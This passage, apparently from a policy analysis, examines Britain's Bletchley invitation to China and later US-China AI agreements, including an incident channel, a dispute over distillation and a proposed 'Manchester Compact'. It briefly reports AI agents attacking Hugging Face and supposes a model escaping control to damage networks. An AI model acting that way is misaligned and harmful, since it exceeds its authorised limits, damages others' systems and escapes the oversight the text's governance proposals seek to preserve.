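In April 2024 Raimondo and Donelan signed a memorandum under which the American and British institutes would develop tests together and explore exchanging staff. Later that year the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. This joint testing is the best evidence that the invitation did not damage American confidence in Britain. If Washington had thought British officials might let secrets reach Beijing, it would have had good reason to keep those officials away from unreleased models.

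Cooperation between the security services also continued. In October 2023, a month after Cleverly confirmed the invitation, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, appeared in California with counterparts from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They accused China of stealing technology on an enormous scale. In March 2024 Dowden, who had defended the invitation, blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for breaking into Britain's Electoral Commission. The United States announced charges against seven Chinese nationals the same day.

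There is no public sign that an ally withheld information from Britain because of the invitation. An ally could have done so privately, but would have had little reason to, because Britain had kept China out of the testing agreement. Allies might have reacted differently if Britain had given China a full part in that work.

Britain's relations with Washington later became more difficult for other reasons. In December 2025 the Trump administration suspended a three-month-old technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over a dispute about trade barriers. On AI summits the two governments were closer to each other than to China, since both had refused to endorse the Paris statement that February.

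### What Washington and Beijing agreed in writing

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. Their governments published separate accounts of the meeting, as usual. An agreement reported in both accounts is firmer than one reported by only one side.

| Meeting | Reported by both governments | Reported by one government |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, California, November 2023 | Official talks on AI | United States: the talks should address the risks of advanced AI |
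| Officials, Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views, with no agreement | United States: concern about Chinese misuse of AI. China: objection to American restrictions |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | United States: both will call the technology "super intelligence" |
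| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific agreement on AI | United States: humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |

The talks promised in 2023 led to only one official session under Biden, in Geneva, which ended without a joint statement. Afterwards, the United States publicly complained about China's use of AI, and China complained about US restrictions on its access to the technology.

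The nuclear agreement had more substance. Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. But the agreement included no way to verify compliance, and it required little of either leader because neither country was known to be planning to let AI launch its weapons.

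Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not make it formal. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and said on 20 September that the dialogue now existed. Bessent had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

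Both ideas appeared in writing after Xi's visit to Washington that week. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains almost the same sentences, so officials had probably negotiated this passage line by line.

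The main difference is that the fact sheet replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese list does not mention it and still refers to AI. Though trivial, the disagreement shows why one government's account of a private conversation needs checking against the other's.

The agreement on incidents left out most of what a channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

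Experts disagreed about how much trust the two governments needed first. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, thought an incident channel could work without trust, because the two sides would only need to recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. He recommended naming contacts, agreeing on how to classify incidents and setting emergency procedures.

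Sun is right that the governments can set up a channel without trusting each other, but they would need some trust to use it well. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington could have used the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Chinese officials would still have had to decide whether to believe this explanation, probably within hours. Evidence from OpenAI would have helped, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noted that the plan had no role for the private sector.

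Earlier direct lines between the United States and China are a discouraging precedent. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China has sometimes cut off contact to protest about other matters, as Drexel had warned.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced less in writing. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

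Xinhua's account does not mention military AI. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since China had already accepted a narrower version of the idea for nuclear weapons. But his version would cover far more, including ordinary targeting and surveillance. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing a target to looking at a screen. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

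### Spying and distillation

Two disputes over secrets continued alongside these talks. The dispute in Westminster began before the summit, when police arrested the parliamentary researcher. In April 2024 prosecutors charged him and a second man with passing information to China, which both men denied. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025, a few weeks before the trial was due to start.

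The head of the prosecution service said that the government had not supplied evidence that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. Conservatives accused the Labour government of letting the case collapse to please Beijing. Ministers replied that the evidence had to reflect the policy of the previous, Conservative government, which had avoided calling China a threat so plainly.

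The invitation did not cause this dispute, because the alleged spying had ended months earlier. But prosecutors later had problems with the same careful language that had let Sunak call China a challenge and still invite it. Britain remained suspicious of China after the summit. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament that Chinese intelligence officers were using recruiters on LinkedIn to approach them.

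The American dispute was about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often distill their own models, and the method is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

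Alibaba attended the Bletchley summit, but that would not have helped it with distillation. The method requires a model's answers, which the summit did not provide and which a company can collect through ordinary accounts or resellers. The accusation is therefore not evidence that inviting China led to a leak. It suggests instead that three years of meetings had not persuaded Washington that Chinese companies would respect American rules.

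Officials kept talking despite the public accusation, and Bessent announced the AI dialogue twelve days after it. But AI chips and export controls were still among the main disagreements after the Shenzhen meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### How much the talks owed to Bletchley

Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI two weeks after the summit, but Britain may deserve little credit for this. Preparations for their meeting had started before the summit, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spent several days in Washington in late October, partly to arrange it. Former American officials and Chinese experts had also been discussing military AI since 2019, in unofficial meetings run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

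Bletchley may still have made the agreement slightly easier. By the time the leaders met, both governments had endorsed a text that warned of catastrophic harm from AI, so their officials did not need to argue whether the subject deserved talks. Neither government is known to have said that this mattered.

The connection to the later agreements is weaker. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention nuclear weapons, and the Chinese list from September 2026 does not mention any of the AI summits. By then the two governments had more recent reasons to talk. Chinese models were close behind American ones, and Lim and Kok report that the attack on Hugging Face had made calls for common safety standards more urgent.

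The summits probably helped more when direct talks had stopped. The two governments held no second official session after Geneva while Biden was president, and Trump had been back in office for more than a year before his government agreed to a new dialogue. In the meantime, officials from both countries attended the summits in Paris and New Delhi, and Chinese experts continued to work on the International AI Safety Report. These contacts could not replace direct talks, but they did not depend on relations between the two presidents.

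Britain's summit became less important as a meeting place once Washington and Beijing were talking directly. The two countries build the most capable models and can now discuss the greatest dangers without a host. But other governments have no part in their incident channel. If an American or Chinese model escaped and damaged computer networks in Britain, the British government would need its own way to get information from both countries.

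### The Manchester Compact

Britain began looking for a larger role in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement, and presented the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain's record only partly supports that description. It invited China to Bletchley despite allies' objections, but left China out of the work on testing.

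Burnham gave the plan a name on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that he would seek a "Manchester Compact". He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants governments to agree on four safeguards:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
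- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves public purposes such as medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

China already belongs to the G20, so Britain does not need to invite it or defend its presence to Parliament. Membership does not quite guarantee attendance, since the United States announced in late 2025 that it would not invite South Africa to meetings during its presidency. But Britain has shown no interest in excluding China, and an agreement on frontier AI without China would make little sense.

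The G20 works by consensus, which gives China more influence than it had over the agreements on Bletchley's second day. China should have little trouble accepting the first safeguard, because Xi already says AI must remain under human control. Independent checks will be harder to agree on. China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement, which promoted outside evaluations of frontier models, and the compact would need to specify who counts as independent and whose models they may examine.

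The United States may be harder to persuade than China. At the Shenzhen meeting of Pacific leaders in November, Trump said his country opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Burnham could try to meet this objection with a voluntary text like Sunak's in 2023. But a voluntary promise to let independent experts check frontier models would still place more demands on American companies than the Bletchley Declaration did.

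In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House assessment published in December, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on safeguards against losing control of AI but needs the support of both the United States and China. If either refuses, Britain could still gather a smaller group of willing governments. That might produce stronger commitments, as the testing statement did, but it would leave out one of the two countries whose developers matter most.

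The timetable adds to the difficulty. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes tight deadlines, internal disagreements, American reservations and Chinese ambitions. Britain plans to seek the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the United States or China refuses, British legislation could therefore be delayed too.

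Burnham has offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute to other countries, but it is unclear from the announcement whether that includes China. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Trump and Xi have said they intend to attend each other's summits this year, so Xi may be there. China could then discuss British proposals on AI safety as a full member of the group, which it could not do at Sunak's second session, which produced the agreement on testing.
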